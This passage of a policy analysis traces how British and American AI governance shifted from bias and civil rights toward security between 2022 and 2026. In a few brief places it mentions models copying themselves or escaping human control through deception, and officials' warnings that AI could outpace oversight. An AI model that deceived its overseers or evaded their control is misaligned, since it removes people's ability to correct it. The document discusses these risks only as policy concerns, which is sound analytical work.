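On the same day, Kyle (2025) used slightly different words in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament. He wrote that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". But that was never part of the institute's task in the 2023 paper. The Equality Act 2010 already defines discrimination, and the institute's task was to measure whether a model's outputs were biased.

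Kyle did not need a vote for any of this, because the institute was a directorate of his department. He could rename it before informing Parliament. Members could object, but he did not need what Roe calls formal support from them.

### Whether the work changed

In the February release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus "from the start has been on security". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, disagreed. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he warned that the government risked failing to address a range of harms it had promised to tackle, and pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade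 of ethical considerations".

Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, compared Hogarth's claim with what the institute had done. The institute had invited grant applications on how AI might manipulate public opinion and how it might reinforce social biases in transport or emergency services. Meyer suspected that Britain was falling into line with President Trump, who had just cancelled his predecessor's order on AI. The timing is consistent with this, since both countries had refused that week to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. But Kyle gave other reasons in his letter, and the timing alone cannot show what motivated him.

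AI Now, the American institute where Khlaaf and Myers West work, worried about how well AISI would examine the risks it still covered, while Ada Lovelace was concerned about the harms it would stop examining. Khlaaf did not mention bias in AI Now's statement. She welcomed signs that AISI might examine the risks of using frontier models in defence, but feared that superficial checks would approve such systems "before they are ready". She also wanted the testing kept separate from partnerships with industry. The government had announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic in the same release as the new name, although a different unit had arranged it.

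The institute's later work partly supports both sides. Its May 2025 research agenda listed cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, but also "societal resilience" and "human influence". Work on manipulation and psychological effects, two of the societal impacts named in 2023, continued under "human influence". Bias, discrimination and privacy had no heading of their own.

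The best evidence that some social research survived is a study of persuasion in the journal *Science*, which the AI Security Institute has featured on its homepage. Nearly 77,000 people took part in experiments testing whether 19 models could change their minds on political questions. Extra training and well-chosen instructions made the models much more persuasive but also tended to make their claims less accurate, so the study is research on misinformation even if its title doesn't say so. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 also covered emotional reliance on chatbots. It included a survey in which about a third of British adults said they had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year.

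A study this large takes a long time to prepare, so the team may have begun it under the old name. It also fits the new name easily, because a hostile state could use a persuasive chatbot to influence an election, and Kyle had spoken of people who would use AI against Britain's institutions and democratic values. A study of whether a model gives worse medical advice to women would fit much less easily, because it involves no obvious adversary.

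The rest of the institute's prominent output fits the new name more closely. According to DIGIT's coverage of the trends report, models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to about 50 percent in 2025, and the length of some cyber tasks they could finish alone was doubling roughly every eight months. In a more recent comparison, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

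Meyer's report also suggested, wrongly as it turned out, that the institute no longer seemed to be working on loss of control. On 30 November 2026 the institute published its directors' letter to the new prime minister, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", a view they called highly uncertain, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also wrote that present safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

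Burnham's response was as alarmed as anything said in Munich, but he wanted to protect something broader. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he says that the world is nearing "a dangerous tipping point" and that humans must always keep control of AI. His proposals are mild by comparison. He wants the G20 countries to agree that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts should check their work. These are precautions against a risk, and he has not asked for emergency powers.

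Hogarth was therefore roughly right about the institute's main focus, since three of its four original priorities concerned misuse, safeguards or control. He was wrong if he meant that social harms had never been part of its job. Kyle's promise that the institute's work would not change is hard to reconcile with the sentence in his own press release that removed bias from that work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism holds for bias and discrimination, but not for every social harm.

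### How child abuse images became a matter for AISI

The testing priorities of 2023 included cybercrime but not child sexual abuse. The institute began working on child sexual abuse through the "criminal misuse" team that Kyle announced in Munich. The team works with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police and domestic security, and one of its first subjects was how to stop abusers from using AI to make abuse images. Earlier that month the government had promised to outlaw AI tools built to make such images.

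These images reached a security institute because the Home Office deals with both terrorists and child abusers, and because AISI had people who knew how to test models. Nobody argued that the images threatened the nation's survival. Bigo had described the same pattern among border police. Classifying the images as a security risk does have practical advantages. Offenders act deliberately and adapt to new safeguards, so testers need to think like attackers. Testers also cannot publish what a failed safeguard produced.

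Testing for such images raised a legal problem that does not arise with fraud or malware. Making an indecent image of a child is a crime in Britain even if the image is artificial, so a tester who asks a model for one to see whether it refuses may have made an illegal image if the safeguard fails. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) explains that developers therefore could not safely test their models for this. CARE, a Christian charity, also cites figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, which is licensed to search for this material and found that the amount generated by AI had doubled in a year.

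On 12 November 2025, Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, proposed adding a "technology testing defence" to the Crime and Policing Bill, then before the House of Lords (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). The defence would cover tests for child abuse material, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Technology companies and child protection charities could act as "authorised testers". The bill became law on 29 April 2026.

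Section 72 of the same statute, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), makes it a separate offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply something designed to create child abuse images, with up to five years in prison. Members of the three intelligence agencies have a defence if they were doing their agency's work, as do staff of Ofcom, the communications regulator, if they were carrying out its online safety functions. Anyone else has a defence if they can prove that they acted to prevent or investigate crime. The section does not name AISI, whose staff would probably have to rely on that last defence or on a minister's permission.

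Companies and charities would also need permission. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the testing defence lets the Secretary of State authorise particular organisations to possess image generators for purposes such as finding out what the models can do. Parliament itself has not authorised any tester.

The law is also only partly in force. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that certain provisions took effect on 29 June 2026, but in August the official text still marked the new offence as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. Developers who run these tests still risk prosecution unless the defence has taken effect and a minister's permission covers the work.

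A minister proposed an exception to the criminal law, and Parliament debated and passed it in a public statute, so this is not securitization under the strict definition. The case shows that testers can get special legal protection through ordinary politics when most people accept the reason for it. A similar exception for bias tests would serve little purpose, because making a model produce a biased answer in a laboratory is not a crime.

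### Money, staff and legal powers

AISI had a large budget before it changed its name. Sunak's government put an initial £100 million into the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade if the need remained. DSIT's annual report (2026) lists £240 million for the four years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year, and calls it "continued investment". These sums do not suggest that the new name brought a sudden increase in funding.

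The government counted just over 30 technical staff at the institute in May 2024, and DSIT's report gives a figure of over 100 two years later. But the institute was already hiring quickly before it changed its name in February 2025, so the growth may have had little to do with the name change.

Much less money goes to work on bias. The Fairness Innovation Challenge, the first programme Kyle mentioned to Onwurah, opened in October 2023 with up to £400,000 for a few projects. It predates the institute, so it did not replace anything AISI gave up. The government later created an £11 million innovation fund for AI assurance. The main regulators enforcing the law are the Equality and Human Rights Commission and, where personal data are involved, the Information Commissioner's Office.

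| Body or programme | Money | What it has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £60 million a year on average, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Risks from advanced AI |
| Information Commissioner's Office | £11 million through DSIT in 2025–26, plus fees | All data protection law |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | About £17 million a year in the early 2020s | All equality and human rights law |
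| AI Assurance Innovation Fund | £11 million in total | New methods of checking AI |
| Fairness Innovation Challenge | Up to £400,000 in total | Bias in AI systems |

The figures are not fully comparable. The Information Commissioner gets most of its income from fees paid by organisations that handle personal data, so £11 million greatly understates its budget. Testing frontier models also requires expensive computers and specialists whom companies would pay far more, while a discrimination inquiry mostly needs lawyers and investigators. Even so, the equality regulator had less than a third of AISI's yearly average to cover its whole field, from wheelchair access to equal pay, and AI could only be a small part of that work.

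AISI has none of the legal powers held by the Information Commissioner, who can demand documents, inspect a company's systems and impose fines, or by the equality regulator, which can open formal investigations. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, but the episode showed that being named a security institute had not given it any right to see the models it was supposed to test.

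The split between the regulators and AISI weakens the argument that other parts of government could simply take over work on bias. The regulators can force a company to answer questions about a system in use, but they have fewer people who could test a frontier model. AISI has the staff to do so and usually gets early access through its agreements with the companies, but its minister told it to concentrate on other work.

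Burnham's reorganisation in July 2026 made it even less clear who was responsible for bias. He broke up DSIT, the department Kyle had assigned it to. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and the Office for Equality and Opportunity moved from the Cabinet Office to the housing ministry. Responsibility for misinformation went to the culture ministry. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* lists no new department for work on bias in AI.

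After a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry in November 2026, which Burnham said AI had probably assisted, his office pointed to another £500 million in the Budget. That money is for testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government has not said how much of it is for AISI.

### What AISI publishes and what it keeps back

AISI publishes research papers, findings about general trends, and Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which institutes in several other countries use. It does not publish everything it learns about particular models. By mid-2026 it had tested more than 30 models, but its trends report mostly combines the results without identifying individual models. A reader can learn that models have become much better at hacking, but not which company's model was the most dangerous or whether the company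 fixed it before release.

The institute withheld such details under its old name too. The 2023 paper said the institute would share findings with the public, companies and other governments only "as appropriate", and in May 2024 the institute published results for five models, using colours in place of their names. It had said from the beginning that it would not declare any model safe or take responsibility for its release. The renaming therefore cannot explain most of the secrecy, though closer work with defence and intelligence bodies could well add to it.

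There are good reasons for some of these limits. A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards on biological weapons would help the next person who tried. Companies also hand over unreleased products voluntarily and might stop if the institute published embarrassing results. But that gives the institute an interest in staying on good terms with the companies it examines, which is close to what Khlaaf feared. She did not, however, point to a result that AISI had softened or suppressed.

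Allied governments can learn more than the public. Kyle promised in his written statement to share the research with Britain's allies, and the AI Security Institute lists briefing officials in the UK and allied countries among its main tasks. The directors' letter of November 2026 began as a briefing of this kind for the prime minister, and the institute published it because Burnham asked it to.

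## How US federal policy separated security from civil rights, 2022 to 2025

Peter Kyle removed bias from the British institute's work with one sentence in a press release. The United States separated security from civil rights over about three years, through a series of orders and memoranda from two presidents. President Biden's officials started with civil rights, and in 2023 they covered discrimination, fraud and weapons in a single order, but backed each with very different powers. President Trump's officials narrowed the civil rights part, kept most of the security testing and redefined "bias".

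### Starting from civil rights

In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). Its five principles were that automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate and should protect people's data, and that people should get notice and an explanation and be able to turn to a human instead. None of the principles was about weapons or hostile states. OSTP pointed to harms it considered well documented, such as biased patient-care systems and hiring algorithms that reproduced old inequities. The officials who announced the Blueprint, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), presented it as a way to protect civil rights "in the algorithmic age".

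OSTP defined algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified different treatment or impacts" that disfavour people because of race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. The word "impacts" means the definition also covers systems that unintentionally hurt one group more than another. Trump's officials later objected to counting unintentional harm as discrimination more than to almost anything else in Biden's AI policy.

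The Blueprint was not binding. HR Policy Association, an employers' group, told its members so in *White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), quoting the notice that the document "does not constitute U.S. government policy". ChatGPT came out less than two months later, and the White House began working on something stronger.

### One order with unequal powers

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Its first paragraph listed "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation" alongside lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. The order had eight guiding principles, including one on safety and security, one on equity and civil rights, and one on consumers.

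Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that the order's language was mostly about regulation and hardly at all about the military, but the order also relied on defence powers. Biden told the Commerce Department to make companies report on their largest models under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

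Until the department set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their red-team tests.

Biden's definition of red teaming included looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". But before the government had written any guidance, the tests that companies had to report concerned biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence on real or virtual events, and models that copy themselves. A developer that found its model marking down women's job applications could probably have left this out of its report. The government never published the results it received.

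Biden also used emergency powers, based on the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015, to order rules that would require cloud companies to report foreign customers training powerful models. This part of the order comes closest to an extraordinary measure in the Copenhagen School's sense, although presidents have routinely renewed that emergency every year.

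On discrimination, Biden mostly told officials to use existing laws. He directed the attorney general to convene the heads of the federal civil rights offices within 90 days, and other departments to write guidance on hiring and on tenant-screening software. On fraud and other consumer harms, he "encouraged" independent agencies such as the FTC to use their full authority.

The difference made sense because discrimination in hiring and lending was already illegal, while no law required a developer to tell the government that its model could help someone make a pathogen. But the difference meant that most of the new duties on companies came from the security sections. The civil rights sections depended on how much officials wanted to enforce existing law, so the next administration could easily undo them.

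### Rules for the government's own AI

The strictest civil rights rules covered the government's own use of AI. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which tells agencies how to carry out the president's policies, issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which created two classes of AI. AI was "rights-impacting" if agencies relied on it for decisions that significantly affected people's civil rights, privacy, opportunities or access to services. It was "safety-impacting" if those decisions significantly affected human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Software that ranks applicants for public housing would be rights-impacting, and software that opens the gates of a dam would be safety-impacting.

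For both classes, agencies had to assess the likely impact, test the system in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team review it. They had to stop using any system that did not meet these requirements by 1 December 2024, unless they had an extension or a waiver. For rights-impacting AI, OMB also required agencies to check whether the model could use other data, such as postcodes, as a stand-in for race. Agencies also had to compare the model's accuracy across demographic groups, reduce harmful disparities and consult the communities affected.

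The memo did not cover AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence and military networks. OMB (2024) reported that commenters on the draft feared agencies would use this exemption to shield AI in policing and immigration. Labeling those uses as national security would have removed the duty to check for discrimination in the areas where people had most reason to want it.

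Biden partly closed this gap in October 2024, when he issued a national security memorandum on AI together with the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). All federal AI now came under either the budget office's rules or the Framework. The Framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on a person's immigration status. They also could not remove humans from decisions critical to the president's use of nuclear weapons.

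Other security uses, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, counted as "high-impact". For these uses, the White House required agencies to look for unlawful discrimination and for "significant disparities" between demographic groups. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement for up to a year at a time, and departments had to publish how many waivers they had granted.

The Framework would have only partly helped the traveller stopped at the passport desk. It would have required officials to test the matching software for differences between groups, but not to tell her about it, because the duty to notify people of adverse decisions covered only federal employees and job applicants.

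In the memorandum, the White House divided the testing of companies' models among several agencies. The US AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department, would be in charge of voluntary unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for models that act on their own. These tests would also cover, "as appropriate", privacy, discrimination and bias, and freedom of expression. The National Security Agency would run classified tests of hacking ability, the Energy Department would examine nuclear risks, and several agencies would plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats.

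The memorandum still covered both security and bias, but it set deadlines for many of the security tests and none for bias tests. The institute, for example, had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models for capabilities that might threaten national security. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told FedScoop that the memorandum took "a very, very broad view of national security", which he attributed to a decade of change in the term's meaning.

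### What Trump revoked and what he kept

Trump rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* records. This ended both the duty to report red-team results and the order's civil rights programme, so his first step on AI did not favour security over civil rights. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. On 23 January, in Executive Order 14179, Trump called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He also made it national policy to keep American dominance in AI to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

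He also told the budget office to revise its 2024 memo. In a March letter published by the ACLU (2025), a coalition of researchers and civil rights groups asked the office to keep the memo's minimum safeguards and public lists of government AI systems. The replacement, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), kept more of them than the coalition might have feared. It merged the two classes into one, "high-impact AI", which covers effects on both rights and safety.

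| | Biden's memo, March 2024 | Trump's memo, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | Rights-impacting, safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Deadline for the safeguards | December 2024 | April 2026 |
| Testing and impact assessment before use | Required | Required |
| Ending use of AI that does not comply | Required | Required |
| Comparing accuracy across demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not mentioned |
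| Notifying people harmed by a decision | Required for rights-impacting AI | Removed |
| Letting people opt out | Required for rights-impacting AI | Removed |
| Human review and appeal | Where appropriate | Where appropriate |

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, closely compared the Biden and Trump memos and found the continuity more striking than the changes. They noted that the words "equity" and "bias" had disappeared. Biden's officials had told agencies to reduce harmful disparities whether or not they were illegal, while Trump's officials referred to violations of existing law. Some cuts may only have been editing, since the new memo is about a third shorter.

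Friedler helped write the Blueprint and worked on the 2024 memo, so she has some interest in showing that her work survived, but the texts support her. Agencies must still assess effects on civil rights, and OMB still lists discriminatory outputs as a source of risk. One reason, as Friedler and Selbst explain, is that a 2020 statute, which Trump signed, requires OMB to address civil rights in such guidance.

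Biden's national security memorandum lasted longer, until Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that Biden's memorandum burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* objects that the new text tells agencies to respect constitutional rights but gives them little guidance on how to do so. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, is less critical.

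### Disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing "disparate-impact" liability. Under this doctrine, a practice that treats everyone alike on paper can still be illegal if it harms one group much more than another without sufficient justification. Although the order was not about AI, it made the policy change with the widest effect on discrimination by algorithms.

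Suppose a company uses a model to screen 700 applicants. The model passes 300 of the 500 white applicants, or 60 percent, and 60 of the 200 Black applicants, or 30 percent. Federal guidelines from 1978 suggest comparing the two rates, and treat a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. Here the ratio is one-half. The four-fifths threshold is only a rule of thumb, because in a small group one or two decisions can change the ratio greatly.

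The gap alone does not make the company liable. Suppose the model deducts points for a long commute, and Black applicants in that city tend to live further from the office. The company can defend itself by proving that the commute rule is job-related and necessary to the business, perhaps because people with long commutes soon quit. The applicants can still win if they show that an equally good method would do less harm and that the company refused to adopt it. If the model ignored commuting, it might pass 290 white applicants (58 percent) and 100 Black applicants (50 percent), a ratio of 86 percent. If the new employees were just as good, the company would have trouble defending the old rule.

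Without this doctrine, the applicants would have to prove disparate treatment, which generally means showing that the company intended to treat them worse because of their race. That is hard when a model found the pattern by itself in old data and nobody at the company noticed. Friedler and Selbst therefore consider disparate impact a much more important theory for algorithms.

Trump argues that employers who fear such lawsuits will hire by race to even out their numbers, which would itself be discrimination. Justice Antonin Scalia had warned in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that the doctrine would one day have to be reconciled with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The worry is reasonable, since a cautious employer may drop a useful test or quietly balance its hiring by race. But the law already forbids employers to adjust test scores by race, and the company in the example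 could fix its model without looking at anyone's race. The two sides disagree about whether an unequal result should be enough to make a company explain itself.

Trump also said that the disparate-impact doctrine "violates our Constitution". Friedler and Selbst reply that this is not current law. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment in 1971, Congress wrote them into statute in 1991, and a president cannot repeal a statute.

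The president can decide what federal lawyers work on. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles job discrimination complaints, told its staff to close pending disparate-impact cases by the end of September 2025. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact in programmes that receive federal money. Workers can still sue at their own expense. Derek Mobley says that software from the company Workday screened out older applicants, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed him to invite others across the country to join his age discrimination case.

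### From safety institute to CAISI

Biden's Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within NIST, the federal standards agency. Congress gave it about $10 million for 2024, a small fraction of what Britain was spending on its own institute. The institute began to change direction before it was renamed. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from the institute's outside research partners, and had made "reducing ideological bias" a priority.

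On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that these standards would no longer hold back innovators. In the same statement he told CAISI to test models for national security risks, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also told it to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems and to represent American interests abroad against burdensome regulation.

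Lutnick criticized officials for using the word "security" to get powers they could not otherwise justify, a criticism familiar from securitization theory. But he wanted a narrower security remit, without the civil rights tests that Biden's memorandum had allowed. All three of his examples were also on Biden's list. He did not name models that act on their own, although the words "such as" meant his list could include them.

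The word "demonstrable" doesn't explain Lutnick's choice of subjects. Anyone with a thousand job applications can demonstrate that a model prefers men by changing the names and counting the results. Demonstrating that a model would help someone build a biological weapon is much harder, because testers cannot safely complete the experiment. A better defence of Lutnick's list is that a small office needs clear priorities and few other bodies can do this kind of test. Kyle had at least told Parliament which part of the British government would take over work on bias, whereas Lutnick's statement did not assign the American work to anyone.

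### Bias as ideology

In July 2025, the White House used "bias" in a different sense. *America's AI Action Plan* proposed that the government buy large language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias". It called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks, and for CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeated the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. The plan also gave CAISI a leading role in testing frontier models for cyber and weapons risks.

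On the day the plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It set "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" as conditions for language models that agencies buy. Trump described diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the most destructive ideologies in AI. He gave the example of a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when people asked for pictures of them.

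Google's Gemini model did produce such images, and in February 2024 Google apologised and stopped it from generating pictures of people for several months. Adjustments meant to make the results more diverse had made some of them inaccurate. Trump also mentioned a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people. A civil rights lawyer could call that refusal unequal treatment by race in the traditional sense. The government has a fair reason not to buy a chatbot that distorts history, whichever political side the distortion favours.

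The order deals with what a model says about race and sex, while the 2024 memo dealt with what happens to people when an agency relies on a model. A benefits system that wrongly accuses Black claimants of fraud twice as often as white ones could still give neutral answers about history. Testers would find the false accusations by comparing the system's decisions with the facts. Putting matched questions to a chatbot, which is how they would find political slant, would not reveal them.

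The order worked through contracts and allowed exceptions for national security systems. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to private customers. In December 2025 the budget office told agencies to ask suppliers for documents explaining how their models work and for a way to report bad answers. These requirements were fairly modest, and ordinary procurement law was enough to impose them.

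### Who was left to enforce civil rights law

Discrimination by AI remained illegal in 2025, but the federal offices that might have dealt with it had fewer people and different orders.

| Office | AI it might examine | Changes in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department, Civil Rights Division | Policing, housing and lending systems | About 70 percent of its lawyers had left or were leaving by the end of May |
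| Homeland Security, Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties | Border and immigration systems | The department moved in March to dismiss nearly all of about 150 staff |
| Education Department, Office for Civil Rights | School monitoring and discipline software | Closed 7 of 12 regional offices; White House sought $91 million for 2026, down from $140 million |
| EEOC | Hiring software | White House sought $435 million for 2026, down from $455 million |
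| Labor Department, Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs | Hiring by federal contractors | Trump revoked the 1965 order behind most of its work, and the White House proposed to close it |

NPR reported the Justice Department figure. When advocates sued over the cuts at Homeland Security, the department said the office would keep carrying out its legal duties. In December, the Education Department called back some of its dismissed staff to work on a backlog of complaints.

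These changes were part of Trump's wider effort to shrink many agencies and turn civil rights enforcement against diversity programmes, which he regards as discrimination. They had little to do with AI, and the money did not move to AI security. The EEOC's proposed budget was still more than 40 times what Congress had given the AI Safety Institute for 2024, although the EEOC had to cover every kind of job discrimination in the country. The cuts are therefore not evidence that calling AI a security matter took money from civil rights, but they do weaken the argument that a testing centre can safely leave bias to other agencies.

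### Fraud, chatbots and children

The FTC kept bringing AI cases, mostly about false claims. Its chair under Biden, Lina Khan, announced five in September 2024, including one over a "robot lawyer" that allegedly could not do a lawyer's work. In December 2024 the agency accused IntelliVision of claiming without evidence that its face recognition was free of racial and gender bias. The FTC could address bias as false advertising only because the company had made that claim. Rite Aid had made no such claim, so in that case the FTC had to show that the company's system injured people.

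Andrew Ferguson, Trump's choice as FTC chair, continued to bring cases over plain deception. In April 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which claimed 98 percent accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text, though the tool was right only 53 percent of the time in a test on general writing. In August the agency sued Air AI, accusing it of misleading small businesses about how much they could earn with its automated sales calls.

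Ferguson was less willing to hold a developer responsible for what its customers might do. He had dissented when the FTC, under Khan, acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed fake product reviews. In the Action Plan, the White House asked the agency to review such cases, and in December 2025 the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, saying it burdened innovation without a sound legal basis. The agency had also become smaller and less independent. Ferguson told Congress that he planned to cut its staff from about 1,300 to 1,100, and Trump had dismissed its two Democratic commissioners.

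Protecting children was the main exception to the lighter approach. In September 2025, after parents sued chatbot companies over teenagers' suicides, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test chatbots for harm to young users. The order was part of a study, in which the agency can compel answers without accusing anyone of breaking the law or calling chatbots a national security threat. The companies gave their test records to the FTC but not to the public.

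In the Take It Down Act of May 2025, Congress also made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this rule, whereas Britain gave part of its work on AI abuse images to a security institute.

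### The states step in

States took over parts of both the civil rights and the security work. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers, even unintentionally. In July 2025, Massachusetts obtained $2.5 million from the student lender Earnest after alleging that its AI lending model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Texas's AI law, also in force since January 2026, instead forbids intentional discrimination and does not treat unequal results alone as proof of intent.

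California now requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. Another state law requires developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold Biden had used, to report serious safety incidents to the state. The largest of these developers must also publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

In December 2025, Trump tried to limit state AI laws with the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In its first sentence, he linked American leadership in AI to "national and economic security and dominance". He then criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on different groups. He thus used the language of security in a case against a civil rights law.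 He also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The order could not cancel any state law by itself. Congress could, but in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump asked his advisers to draft a new proposal for Congress that would leave state child safety laws in place.

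## Classified testing of AI models in the United States since June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. In June President Trump signed an order that put the head of an intelligence agency in charge of deciding which models the government should examine before release. The test and the score at which a model counts as dangerous are both classified. The order also displaced CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that had done most of the government's testing.

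### The model behind the order

Anthropic at first released Mythos only to a limited group of companies and organisations, which used it to look for weaknesses in software. Britain's AISI tested a preview version and published its findings on 13 April. The model did better than its predecessors at capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. It also improved significantly on multi-step simulated attacks. This is probably the more worrying result, because a real break-in takes a long chain of actions and earlier models tended to go wrong partway through.

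Trump pulled a first version of his AI executive order when technology executives had already assembled at the White House for the signing (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order*). According to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, that draft would have let companies give the government access to their models up to 90 days before release. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which cut the period to 30 days.

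The order doesn't name Mythos or Anthropic, but the timing fits, and both Cooper's team, lawyers advising AI companies, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* trace the order to the new hacking abilities. Trump wrote that advanced AI brought "new national security considerations" and mentioned adversaries mainly as thieves of American technology, without naming a country. Testing every powerful model, regardless of who might misuse it, is closer to what Corry calls riskification than to a response to a particular enemy. The White House was also reluctant to call it regulation. King & Spalding (2026) quote a social media post in which the White House denied overseeing AI models, saying that doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

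### Section 3, clause by clause

The testing rules are in section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for companies. The Defense Department had to act through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most secret networks. The departments only had to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

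The benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Trump wrote that the NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. That phrase could mean setting the threshold, applying it to each model, or both.

Biden's threshold was public and depended on the amount of computing used in training, so any company could work out whether it had to report. Trump's threshold depends on what a model can do, so it can cover a small model that hacks well, which Biden's rule would have missed. However, developers cannot run the test themselves. *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, by hightechir, argues that the only way to learn whether a model is covered is to approach the government.

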